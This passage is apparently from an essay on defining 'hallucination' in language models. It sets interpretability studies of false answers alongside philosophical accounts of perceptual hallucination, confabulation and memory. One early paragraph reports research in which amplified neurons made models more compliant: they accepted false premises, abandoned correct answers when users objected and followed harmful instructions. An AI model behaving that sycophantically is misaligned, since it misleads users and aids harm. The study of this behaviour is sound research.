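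When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, to give up a right answer when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user. If that's right, the neurons don't mark hallucination in particular, because a model can be too compliant without hallucinating, as when it gives accurate instructions for making a weapon.

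Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two models with 4 billion weights. Detection worked again, with scores for Gemma 3 4B between 0.63 and 0.97 depending on the questions. But no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, and 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with unselected ones, so a different selection might have worked about as well. Switching the neurons off also lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, which shouldn't happen if the neurons only cause hallucinations.

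*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that hallucinations on questions about popular misconceptions were associated with weak checking of misleading premises. Hallucinations on plain factual questions were instead associated with poor coordination among the parts of the network that retrieve facts.

### False answers that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea that hallucinations share an internal process. They argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned about a subject, and that recall can produce falsehoods as well as truths.

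They illustrate this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It may use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", though he was born in Honolulu. Obama taught law in Chicago but didn't study there, so the example works only if "taught" replaces "studied". They contrast this case with a model that has learned nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston and outputs that she was born in Portland.

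Mor Geva and colleagues had described how a model recalls a fact about a person. The early layers gather information at the tokens of the person's name. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text, then carries it to the last token, and the later layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues used this account to sort false answers. They gave 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then blocked attention from the name and measured how much the output distribution changed.

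The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution before blocking, Q is the distribution after it and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

On this scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the two distributions don't overlap. If the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 and "Honolulu" 0.1, and blocking the name changes both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.15. Cheang and colleagues called a false answer an "associated hallucination" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an "unassociated hallucination" otherwise.

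| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's false answers overall, but the share was higher for famous people. It was about 29% for people whose Wikipedia pages had the most visitors and about 1% for those whose pages had the fewest.

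Cheang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The first three used Llama's internal states:

| What the detector used | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
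| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector worked well on the unassociated hallucinations. On the associated ones, the last two did no better than chance and the best probe did only moderately well. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed showed a similar gap, scoring 0.62 on the associated hallucinations and 0.84 on the unassociated ones.

The researchers also tried training Llama to refuse. In one version, they paired 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with refusals and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions that the model had got right. The trained model refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. A model trained on associated hallucinations instead refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The first model refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those Llama had originally answered correctly,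 so this training did not separate the two groups.

### How much the sorting decides the result

Cheang and colleagues sorted the false answers by an internal measurement and then compared the internal states behind them, so their method partly guaranteed the result. They classed a false answer as an associated hallucination if it depended on the person's name at least as much as an average correct answer does, so it is unsurprising that attention from the name mattered for both associated hallucinations and correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and ran several checks that don't rely on attention.

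In layers before attention has carried much information away from the name, the activations there were about the same size for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated ones. Corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers similarly. In Llama, the separation from correct answers at the last token was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.002 for associated ones, on a scale where 1 means well-defined clusters and 0 means overlapping ones.

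The last check is the least independent, because what attention carries from the name ends up at the last token. The activations at the name are better evidence, and so are the weak results of the probes, which were trained on 1,000 examples of each kind. Sorting by attention might explain why a probe can't use attention to find the associated hallucinations, but the probe could still use any other difference that exists.

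The way the researchers sorted the answers still limits the conclusion. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers must fall below it, yet the researchers kept all the correct answers in one group. Some of them may have more in common with the unassociated hallucinations. A score of 0.69 is well above chance, so associated hallucinations and correct answers are similar inside the network but not identical. The models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, far fewer than some that Gao and colleagues used, and the questions covered four facts about people. The tests didn't include birthplaces, despite the Obama example, or answers longer than a name or date.

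### Similar results by other methods

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by controlling the associations in the training data. They invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to facts such as birthplace. Each person had the fact linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. They trained small models on some of these people and tested how well various detectors, including probes, caught hallucinations. Several detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. Models with up to a billion weights also became worse at learning to refuse questions about unfamiliar people, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller.

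Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using questions from SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Most detectors were barely better than chance where this overlap was greatest. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because articles about famous subjects differ in many other ways, but it extends the finding to larger models. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, they could measure only stated confidence and agreement between answers, both of which rose with the overlap.

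A related pattern appears in the answers alone. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question three times and separated repeated errors from those that varied. One model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. Detectors that check whether answers agree naturally miss repeated errors, and Darshan and colleagues say that much of the gap in detection they first measured between the two kinds of error was circular. A smaller gap remained with other measures. For the two diffusion models, which fill in a reply over many steps, signals from a single run of those steps raised detection of repeated errors to between 0.60 and 0.79.

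The same question can also lead to different kinds of error in different models. Of the 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, there were 181 where the first model repeated its error while the second model's answers varied, and only 17 where the reverse happened.

A false answer may start as a guess and become something like a memory. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied training that rewards a model for a correct final answer regardless of what it wrote while working towards it. If a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" but writes in its working that the mountain is in Arizona, the training reinforces the false statement as well as the answer. Across six models, this raised the rate at which a model picked its own false statement in a multiple-choice test by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with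 0.17 points for false statements that training hadn't rewarded. Models retained statements they had immediately retracted about as strongly as the rest. Atmakuru and Goyal didn't examine activations, so their results suggest how these falsehoods could come to resemble recalled facts inside the network but don't establish that they do.

Probes that detect hallucinations may rely on more than one signal. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words of a question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether a probe's prediction about the truth of the model's answer changed. In 12 models with up to 70 billion weights, some predictions changed a great deal and others hardly at all. Those that hardly changed also stayed much the same when the probe was given activations from the answer without the question.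 Predictions depended on the question more often for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. Detectors that treated the two cases separately performed better, which suggests that hallucinations do not all share the same internal signal.

### Several processes and one kind of error

Hallucinations may be one kind of error with several internal causes, like the wrong time on a clock. A clock can show the wrong time because it has stopped, runs slow or was set to the wrong time zone. A stopped clock is also right twice a day, even though its mechanism is in the same state all day. If hallucinations are like this, no description of the model's internal process will pick out all and only the hallucinations.

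The experiments give fairly good evidence that hallucinations come from different internal processes. These include a misfiring refusal circuit, a guess about an unknown person and a misleading association, and models also make errors when they can state the relevant facts separately. A thought experiment is enough to show that the same process can produce both true and false answers. Suppose a model using greedy decoding was asked in June 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics had been held, and it answered "Tokyo". Given the same prompt that September, after the Paris Games, the network would do exactly the same arithmetic and give the same answer. The first answer would be true and the second false, yet no internal property could distinguish them.

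Even if outdated answers don't count as hallucinations, the surname experiment provides another example. Suppose that, at ρ = 0.9, a model is asked about people who weren't in its training data and gives each the birthplace that goes with their surname. It will be right about roughly nine in ten of them. The rest of each name is random, so nothing in the question distinguishes the people it gets wrong, and the network produces the false answers in exactly the same way as the true ones.

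This rules out an internal property that marks all and only the false answers. A process-based definition could count every surname guess as a hallucination, but then about nine in ten of these hallucinations would be true. A mixed definition would still need a reference to establish which answers are false, and its defenders would have to decide how to treat associated hallucinations. If they include only guesses made without any learned association, they exclude "Obama was born in Chicago". If they also include spurious associations, they can identify them only by checking whether the resulting answer is true, because the same link between Obama and Chicago can also produce a true sentence about where he taught.

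An internal property can still mark a useful subclass. Unassociated hallucinations were 84% of Llama's false answers in the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, and both detection and refusal training worked well on them. A developer has good reason to measure them separately and might give them their own name. But the remaining false answers would be disproportionately about famous people, whom users are likely to ask about.

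### What would show a common property

Defenders of a process-based definition can reply that the tools are crude and most of the models small. A linear probe at one token could easily miss a difference spread over many tokens and layers, and a larger network might encode where its associations came from. Kazei gives this reply some support, finding a much stronger signal of correctness in Llama 3.2 3B than in the Qwen models. On one set of questions, using Llama's activations improved predictions of correctness by 24.9 percentage points over the best classifier without access to them, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei applied the Llama probe to new sets of questions without retraining, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome.

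Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points. Kazei points instead to Meta's training of the Llama models, which included a stage that taught them to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. This partly supports the reply, because it suggests that developers can strengthen such a signal. But if the signal is strong only in models with a certain training history, it can't be what makes an answer a hallucination in general, unless Qwen's invented answers count as something else.

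Kazei didn't sort Llama's errors by association, so the signal might come mostly from the easy cases. A convincing test would start with associated hallucinations and pair each with a correct answer about an equally famous person, in the same form and with the same probability. Researchers would specify the proposed internal property in advance and check whether it separated the pairs, first on the original questions and then on new subjects and models without retraining. They would also need to change the property, without supplying the right answer, and see whether the model stopped giving false answers but kept giving true ones.

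A positive result would be good evidence that hallucinations that now look like ordinary recall share a property. False answers with that property could then form a natural group, which would make a mixed definition much more attractive. The property would probably depend on some conflict or gap in what the model had learned, such as a strong link between Obama and Chicago alongside a weaker record of his birth in Honolulu. If every training document gave the same wrong birthday for someone, there would be no conflict, and the model would recall the false date just as it recalls true ones.

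## The same dispute about human hallucination and confabulation

A person can see a bar stool, or hallucinate one so convincingly that she can't tell the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether seeing and hallucinating are the same kind of mental state in such cases. Some of those who think they are different kinds say that hallucinating can be defined only by contrast with seeing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) divides perceptual experiences into three groups. Someone who sees a red object as red has a veridical, or accurate, perception. Someone who sees a green object as red has an illusion, and someone who seems to see a red object but sees no object has a hallucination. Many philosophers think the conscious experience has the same nature in all three cases, but disjunctivists deny this. Their name comes from J. M. Hinton's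 proposal that "I seem to see a flash of light" means "Either I see a flash of light or I have an illusion of one". Such a sentence can be true in two ways, so it doesn't require an experience that the two cases share.

Disjunctivists often defend naïve realism, the view that when someone sees a stool, the stool itself is part of the experience. That experience can't occur if no stool is there, so hallucinating a stool must be a different kind of mental state.

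### A purely negative definition

M. G. F. Martin proposed a purely negative account of some hallucinations in "The Limits of Self-Awareness" (2004). It covers "causally matching" hallucinations, in which the brain is in the same state as it would be in if the person were seeing. William Fish explains the proposal in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism*. All that anyone can say about the mental nature of such a hallucination is that it is indiscriminable from seeing. An experience is indiscriminable from seeing a bar stool if and only if

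it is not possible to know through reflection that it is not a case of seeing a bar stool.

The definition includes the words "through reflection" to cover cases like that of a patient whose doctor tells her there is no stool. She now knows she is hallucinating, but she learned it from the doctor and not by reflecting on her experience, so the definition still applies.

Seeing a stool also meets this condition, since nobody can know that a case of seeing a stool isn't one. Martin distinguishes seeing from hallucination by their fundamental kind, which is the most specific answer to the question of what an event is. The answer for the first is "seeing a bar stool", but he thinks the most specific answer for the hallucination is that it is indiscriminable from seeing a bar stool.

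Martin says so little about hallucination because of a difficulty that philosophers call screening off. Suppose that scientists put a woman's brain into the state it is in when she sees a stool, but do this in an empty room. She hallucinates a stool. The argument then has four steps:

1. The brain state is sufficient for the hallucination, so it is sufficient for whatever positive nature the hallucination has. Call this nature N. It might be awareness of a mental image, for example.
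2. Her brain is in the same state when she sees a real stool, so N is present then too.
3. In the empty room, N fully explains why there seems to be a stool.
4. N should therefore explain the same thing when she sees a real stool, which leaves the stool's role in her experience with nothing to explain.

Martin accepts that seeing and hallucinating share a property, but he allows only one whose power to explain comes from seeing. He compares it to being an unattended bag in an airport, which causes a security alert whether or not the bag contains a bomb. Unattended bags cause alerts only because some of them contain bombs. Similarly, James shrieks at a hallucinated spider because he can't tell his situation from seeing a real spider, which would make him shriek. This explanation relies on what seeing does, so it doesn't make seeing redundant. A positive nature such as N would explain the shriek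 by itself.

This argument matters mainly to naïve realists, since anyone who thinks that N is all there is to visual experience, with or without a stool, can accept all four steps. Naïve realists can also reject the first step, as Moran does in *Naïve Realism, Hallucination, and Causation*, arguing that a hallucination can occur only if it has a certain kind of cause, which is never present when someone sees. The same brain state would then produce a hallucination in the laboratory but not in front of a stool, and naïve realists could give hallucination whatever positive nature they liked.

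The drawback is that the origin of a brain state has to affect which kind of experience it produces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this less strange with a comparison adapted from Fred Dretske. If forgers copy the machine that prints genuine banknotes, their notes are still counterfeit. Opponents such as A. D. Smith would reply that origin may affect how an experience is classified, but not how it feels.

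Martin also argues that his definition assumes less about people's knowledge of their own minds. Suppose someone is in a state that lacks N, but she can't tell it apart from seeing a stool. Martin would count this as a visual experience, but a theory that defines visual experience by N would not. To rule out such cases, he says, the theory must assume that a careful person is never wrong about whether N is present. Siegel (2004), in *Indiscriminability and the Phenomenal*, replies that this assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because people might always be able to tell experiences from other states without any idea of what experiences consist of.

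### Creatures that cannot reflect

Siegel objects that Martin's definition fails for creatures that have experiences but can't make judgments about them. Suppose a dog hallucinates a rabbit. The dog can't know anything through reflection, so it can't know through reflection that it isn't seeing a rabbit, a food bowl or a postman. Its hallucination is therefore indiscriminable from seeing any of these, and the definition gives no basis for saying that the dog is hallucinating a rabbit in particular.

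Siegel also considers a reading on which two experiences are indiscriminable if the subject is disposed to judge that they are the same. The dog isn't disposed to judge anything. On this reading, its hallucination isn't indiscriminable from any perception, so it wouldn't count as a hallucination.

Martin anticipated the worry and replied that he meant indiscriminability in an impersonal sense. The dog can't compare its experiences, but we can still judge which of them reflection would tell apart. Siegel doubts that this counts as reflection, because the dog isn't reflecting and people could compare its experiences only by studying the dog. When she returned to unsophisticated creatures in *The Epistemic Conception of Hallucination* (2008), one difficulty she raised was how to pick out the state that the imagined reflection is about. Martin can't use the state's positive features, because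 his account gives it none, or its indiscriminability, because that is what he is trying to explain.

Fish's own negative account defines a hallucination by its effects. A dog hallucinates a rabbit if it isn't seeing one but is in a state that makes it behave as it would if it were. For people, the effects include beliefs about what they are seeing. Siegel replies that a sick or lethargic dog might hallucinate a rabbit and do nothing. One could appeal to what the dog would do if it were well, but the natural explanation of why it would give chase is that there now seems to be a rabbit in front of it. That explanation describes how things seem to the dog, which a negative account is supposed to avoid.

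Some human experiences also cause difficulties for the definition. Siegel imagines a virtual-reality version of M. C. Escher's drawing of an impossible staircase. Nobody could see a real staircase like that, so there is no accurate perception to compare the experience with, but it is clearly an experience. Martin answered in a later draft that each part of the scene is indiscriminable from something a person could see. Siegel considers this answer ad hoc. In the lecture notes *Martin's case for disjunctivism*, Speaks (2006) objects that the definition implies that a hallucination can be indistinguishable from seeing but doesn't properly explain how. Martin could hardly explain this more fully, since a fuller explanation would probably give hallucination the kind of positive nature he wants to avoid.

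Most of these problems come from defining hallucination by what the subject could find out. A simpler definition of hallucination as having a visual experience without seeing avoids them, but "visual experience" and "seeing" still need to be explained.

### Accurate experiences that are not seeing

An experience can match the scene perfectly without being a case of seeing. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, imagines a man to whom it looks as if there is a clock on a shelf. There is a clock there, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the man's cortex. If the impression stays the same when someone takes the clock away, Grice says, the man wasn't seeing the clock. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination, because the experience is accurate. In a simpler case from Grice, a man seems to see a pillar in front of him, and there is one there, but a mirror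 hides it and shows him a similar pillar somewhere else. He sees the reflected pillar, although his impression fits the hidden one too.

Grice concludes that we see an object only if it helps cause our impression. This isn't enough, because a hidden torch that lights up a statue at night also helps cause our impression, and we don't see the torch. The object must contribute in the right way, which Grice identifies by examples, such as how a person's hand, in good light, makes it look to them as if there is a hand there. He leaves "a blank space to be filled in by the specialist" where a description of the process would go. People could therefore use "seeing" to mean a particular process long before anyone knew how the retina worked.

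Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, argues that seeing doesn't require the usual process. A blind person could see with a camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, if the equipment produced experiences that matched the scene. Seeing doesn't require a long record of matching experiences either. If a loose wire in the equipment makes contact only once, the person sees for that moment. Someone else might, by luck, have hallucinations that match the scene for years and never see anything.

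For Lewis, what matters is whether the experience would have been different if the scene had been. There must be a large class of possible scenes, sorted into many groups, such that:

- any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it
- any two scenes from different groups would cause different experiences

All the experiences in this table match the scene:

| Case | Usual visual process? | Would the experience change with the scene? | Lewis's verdict |
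|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sight | Yes | Yes | Seeing |
| A prosthetic eye that works well | No | Yes | Seeing |
| A wizard's spell causes a random hallucination, which happens to show the wizard casting it | No | No | Hallucination |
| Electrodes give a blind person an experience of a landscape whenever the light is bright enough, and such a landscape happens to be there | No | Only with the brightness | Hallucination |
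| A healthy eye works normally, but a censor is ready to produce the same experience if the scene changes | Yes | No | Hallucination |

Lewis says the requirement can be met to different degrees, so a person with partial blindness or a crude prosthetic eye may be a borderline case.

The censor is the hardest case. The scene causes the experience through a healthy eye, as in ordinary sight, and the censor never acts. Grice's condition seems to be met, and Lewis admits that it is tempting to call this seeing. He decides against it because the person can no longer tell one scene from another by sight at all. If he is right, whether someone is hallucinating can depend on an idle device outside her head.

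In another of Lewis's examples, a computer predicts a person's random hallucinations a few seconds ahead and projects matching pictures onto a screen in front of him. His experience matches the screen every time, but he still doesn't see the screen, because his experience doesn't depend on the pictures.

Veridical hallucination is also awkward for naïve realists. They sometimes say that a brain state can't be sufficient for seeing a stool, because the stool might not exist. Moran points out that in a veridical hallucination the stool does exist. So naïve realists, like everyone else, need to say how the stool and the experience must be connected for someone to see the stool.

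In this literature, then, a hallucination does not have to be an error, just as Baker and Kanade's "hallucinated" pixels could be accurate.

### Confabulation and poor grounds

People with certain kinds of brain damage may tell false stories about their lives without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a patient who has been in hospital for a month might say that she was at the office yesterday. Psychologists call this confabulation, and many of their definitions require the story to be false. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* (2013) quotes Berrios's broad definition of a confabulation as an inaccurate or false narrative that purports to inform people about the world or the self.

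But suppose the same patient is asked what she had for breakfast. She has no memory of the morning and says "porridge" because she always had it at home. If the hospital did serve porridge, her answer is true, but it came about in much the same way as her story about the office. A definition that requires falsehood would count her answer as confabulation only if she had eaten something else.

William Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* (2005) drops this requirement. By his definition, a person confabulates when she makes a claim and:

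- she believes it
- she has poor grounds for it
- she doesn't know that her grounds are poor
- she should know that they are poor
- she is confident that the claim is true

The patient's answer about porridge qualifies, since the definition doesn't mention truth. Hirstein's *What Is Confabulation?* (2009), an introduction to research on the subject, stresses how unwilling these patients are to admit ignorance.

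The definition also doesn't refer to the brain. *'Faultless' ignorance* (Bortolotti and Cox, 2009) explains why this is appealing. Confabulation occurs in several disorders and in healthy people, the impairments behind it probably have different neural bases, and no single theory explains how it arises. A definition based on surface features can cover all these cases.

However, Bortolotti and Cox argue that existing definitions of this kind don't give sufficient conditions for confabulation. A gambler who is sure that his lucky number will win seems to meet all of Hirstein's conditions, but we would usually call this superstition. Hirstein also requires that the person should know that her grounds are poor. Bortolotti notes in a discussion of *Confabulatory explanations* that she and Cox applied the principle that "ought" implies "can" to his definition. If a brain injury prevents a patient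 from recognizing that her grounds are poor, it seems wrong to say that she should recognize it, and the definition would then exclude some of the clearest cases of confabulation.

Hirstein could say that "should" refers to what a person with a healthy brain would know. His definition would then cover the patient again, but it would rely on a distinction between healthy and damaged brains, which is not a surface feature. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* accepts that definitions that appeal to poor grounds are useful for diagnosis, but holds that we also need to explain how confabulation differs from ordinary mistakes.

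### A missing link or an unreliable process

Philosophers of memory have tried to provide such an account for false and accidental memories. According to the causal theory, remembering an event requires some information from the original experience to survive and help produce the memory. Sven Bernecker, who defends this theory, says that confabulation lacks the proper dependence on the past. The patient, for example, would have said "porridge" whatever the hospital had served. Lewis's condition on seeing requires a very similar dependence.

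Sarah Robins, also a causal theorist, distinguishes confabulation from misremembering. In a common experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", and many later claim wrongly that "sleep" was on the list. Their mistake depends on information they retained from the list, so they are misremembering rather than confabulating.

Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering doesn't require any surviving information from the event. To remember, on his view, is to imagine a past event using a system that reliably produces accurate results. Confabulation occurs when the process is unreliable. The two theories agree on many cases but not all:

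| Case | Accurate? | Link to the event? | Reliable process? | Causal theory | Michaelian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy woman recalls her wedding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remembering | Remembering |
| A student claims that "sleep" was on the list | No | Yes | Yes | Misremembering | Misremembering |
| The patient says that she had porridge | Yes | No | No | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| A healthy man correctly pictures a childhood birthday, though no information from it has survived | Yes | No | Yes | Not remembering | Remembering |
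| A patient whose memory usually fails recalls her wedding from information that survived | Yes | Yes | No | Remembering | Confabulation |

Bernecker objected to Michaelian's account, arguing that a memory can be unjustified and a confabulation justified. Michaelian replied that his account survives these objections, but he conceded part of Bernecker's defence of the causal theory. He then revised his account to give a larger role to failures of monitoring, the process of checking whether to trust what comes to mind.

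The last row of the table seems to favour the causal theory, because it is odd to call a memory a confabulation when it comes from the wedding itself. Michaelian could say that the relevant process is recalling events from surviving information, which may be reliable even in a patient whose memory usually fails. But this is the generality problem again, and we would have to know how the patient's memory came about to choose that description. The case of the man's birthday is harder for causal theorists. Everyday memory involves a lot of reconstruction, and if his memory works as it should, it isn't obvious why the missing causal link should matter.

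### What carries over to a model's output

The model that names Jon Fosse by a lucky guess is a close parallel to the patient's porridge and Grice's clock, whether or not "confabulation" is a good word for what language models do. The parallel doesn't depend on consciousness, but it also doesn't settle how to use the word "hallucination" for models. Philosophers of perception need a word for accurate experiences that aren't instances of seeing, whereas the lawyer with six citations needed a word for invented court cases.

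Lewis's test also applies to language models, and researchers can often use it without examining activations. To check whether a summary depends on its source article, they can change a date in the article and see whether the date in the summary changes too. Testing a fact that the model learned in training would require retraining the model on altered text, which is rarely practical.

Lewis's censor has a counterpart in AI too. Suppose a company adds a filter that changes any answer to the Nobel question to "Jon Fosse" unless the model already gave that answer. The model does give that answer, so the filter does nothing. The system as a whole still fails Lewis's test, because it would give the same answer whatever the model had learned. But the model's weights and activations are exactly what they would be without the filter. A condition on how an output came about therefore doesn't have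 to be a condition on the model's internal states.

Defenders of a process-based definition could use Grice's blank space to start defining hallucination before anyone understands the process. They could point to clear examples and leave researchers to discover what produces them. But this works best if the examples share a mechanism. Confabulation and the false answers in the interpretability experiments probably each have several causes, which is a good reason to prefer a definition based on surface features in both cases.

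Martin's definition doesn't carry over to AI, because it depends on what someone could know by reflecting on her own experience. If the reader takes that person's place, a hallucination is a false statement that readers can't tell from a true one, and an invented court case would be a hallucination for a tourist but not for a judge who knew the real cases. If the model takes that person's place, a version of Siegel's objection applies, because a simple text generator that can't assess anything it writes couldn't tell any of its false answers from true ones.

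Martin's reason for keeping the definition negative doesn't apply to text either. He wanted to preserve the idea that the object a person sees is part of her experience, but nobody thinks that Jon Fosse is part of the sentence that names him. A true output and a false one can come from the same internal process, as the surname guesses do, and still differ in whether they agree with the reference.

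## Cases on which the definitions disagree, and whether one word can cover them

When a chatbot invents a court case, nearly every definition counts the result as a hallucination. The claim is false, nothing in the training data supports it, and the model was filling a gap. Examples like this made the word popular, but they have all three features at once, so we need cases with only some of them to work out which ones matter.

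### A test for dependence

A definition depends on some factor if two cases can be alike in everything else and still receive different verdicts. Whether a day is a public holiday depends on the country, for instance, because the same date can be a holiday in France and not in Japan. For hallucination, we can write a definition as a function D(o, r, s, h) of the output, the reference, the internal state and the training history. It depends on the internal state if there are two states, s and s′, such that

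D(o, r, s, h) ≠ D(o, r, s′, h)

If even one pair of cases differs only in the model's internal state, s, but gets different verdicts under a definition, that definition depends on s. Independence is harder to prove by example, since a pair nobody has thought of might still get different verdicts, so we have to look at the definition's wording. Liu and colleagues' Definition 2 never mentions s, so changing s alone can't change the verdict.

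The test doesn't tell us which definition is best, and it concerns defining hallucination, not detecting it.

### Six constructed cases

The cases below are illustrations. The table after them applies four definitions, each in a simple form:

- On the source definition, a hallucination is a claim that the supplied document doesn't support.
- On the truth definition, it is a false claim.
- On the training-data definition, it is a claim that contradicts the prompt, or that neither the prompt nor the training data support.
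- On the process definition, it is a claim that the model guessed, without using any information about the answer.

A definition could mention a process other than guessing. If the fault were indifference to truth, as Hicks and colleagues hold, the verdict in the last column of the table would be the same for every row.

Two models with the same training data both answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra. One model retained this fact. The other retained only the names of some Australian cities and picked the right one at random.

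On Monday evening a model correctly names a country's prime minister. Parliament replaces her overnight. On Tuesday morning the model receives the same prompt, performs the same computation and names her again.

A model can copy a falsehood from its training data. For example, it might repeat an online encyclopaedia's figure of 3,412 metres for the height of an obscure mountain that is really 3,142 metres high and that no other training document mentions. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a similar real case, in which Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's satire as fact. That system had the satire as a source when it wrote its answer, so the answer was not a hallucination under the source definition.

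Another model learned the mountain's correct height and gives it whenever someone asks plainly. When a user asks for a brochure that makes the mountain sound impressive, the model writes 3,412 metres, which contradicts what it learned.

*A true addition.* A model summarises an article about the Sydney Harbour Bridge and adds that the bridge opened in 1932. The date is correct, and the model learned it in training, but the article doesn't mention it.

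Two models have identical weights, and both give the mountain's height as 3,412 metres. Only one of them was trained on the mistaken encyclopaedia page.

The last case happens all the time in very small models. A model with a single weight that always predicts the average of its training data will have a weight of 3 whether the data are 3 and 3 or 2 and 4. It outputs 3 either way, though 3 occurs only in the first data set. Two large language models would almost never end up with the same weights after training on very different text. But computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding could in principle erase the effect of a single page.

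| Case | Source | Truth | Training data | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court case | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct capital, recalled | – | No | No | No |
| Correct capital, guessed | – | No | No | Yes |
| Officeholder, Monday | – | No | No | No |
| Officeholder, Tuesday | – | Yes | No | No |
| Height copied from a mistaken page | – | Yes | No | No |
| Height misstated against the model's knowledge | – | Yes | Yes | No |
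| True opening date added to a summary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identical weights, mistaken page in the data | – | Yes | No | Same as next row |
| Identical weights, no such page | – | Yes | Yes | Same as previous row |

A dash means that the model had no source document to agree with.

Three pairs of rows satisfy the test. The two models that answer "Canberra" differ only in their internal states, and only the process definition separates them. Only the facts change between Monday and Tuesday, and only the result under the truth definition changes with them. The models with identical weights differ only in their training history, which matters only under the training-data definition. Under the source definition, the same summary would have passed if the article had mentioned 1932.

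An evaluator who thinks it unfair to penalise the model for something that happened overnight can check answers against the facts as they stood when training ended, and Tuesday's answer then passes. The model could also add "as of March" to its answer, which would then remain true after the vote. The first approach changes the facts used for checking and the second changes the claim, so neither affects what the test shows about the truth definition when both are fixed.

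### Identical models with different pasts

The pair with identical weights resembles a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and by coincidence turns a dead tree into a perfect physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that this "Swampman" can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, but the view is consistent, and it makes meaning depend on history as well as present physical state.

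Davidson also gave a more ordinary example, sunburn. Skin is sunburnt only if the sun burnt it, so if two people have identical red patches, one from the sun and one from a lamp, only the first has sunburn. Hallucination is similar under the training-data definition, because whether an output counts as one depends on what the model was trained on.

A definition can reasonably depend on history, as the definition of "sunburn" does by requiring that the sun caused the burn. Whether this definition is useful depends on what a developer wants to do next. Any change to the weights would have the same effect on both models, but correcting the encyclopaedia page before the next round of training would help only the model that learned from it.

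The process definition is less clear in this case than the table suggests. If "recalling" a height just means computing it in a certain way, the two models do the same thing. But in ordinary usage, people can recall only what they have previously learned, and one of these models never encountered the figure. Someone who defines hallucination as a failure to recall therefore has to decide whether recall depends only on the present computation or also on the past. Philosophers of memory have the same disagreement over whether remembering an event requires a causal link to it.

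### What the pairs rule out

Like the question about the latest Summer Olympics, the officeholder case shows that internal state alone can't determine whether an answer is false. Adding the training history or the output distribution wouldn't help, because neither changed overnight.

This result doesn't apply to claims whose truth can't change, such as 7 × 8 = 54, although those can be judged from the output alone, without the internal state. It also doesn't apply to faithfulness. When a model summarises an article, the article is in the prompt, and the network's activations encode both the article and the text the model has written so far. Everything relevant is inside the network, so some property of the internal state could in principle track faithfulness perfectly. This may partly explain why probes did better in the experiments by Villuri and colleagues when the prompt contained the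 premises for a conclusion.

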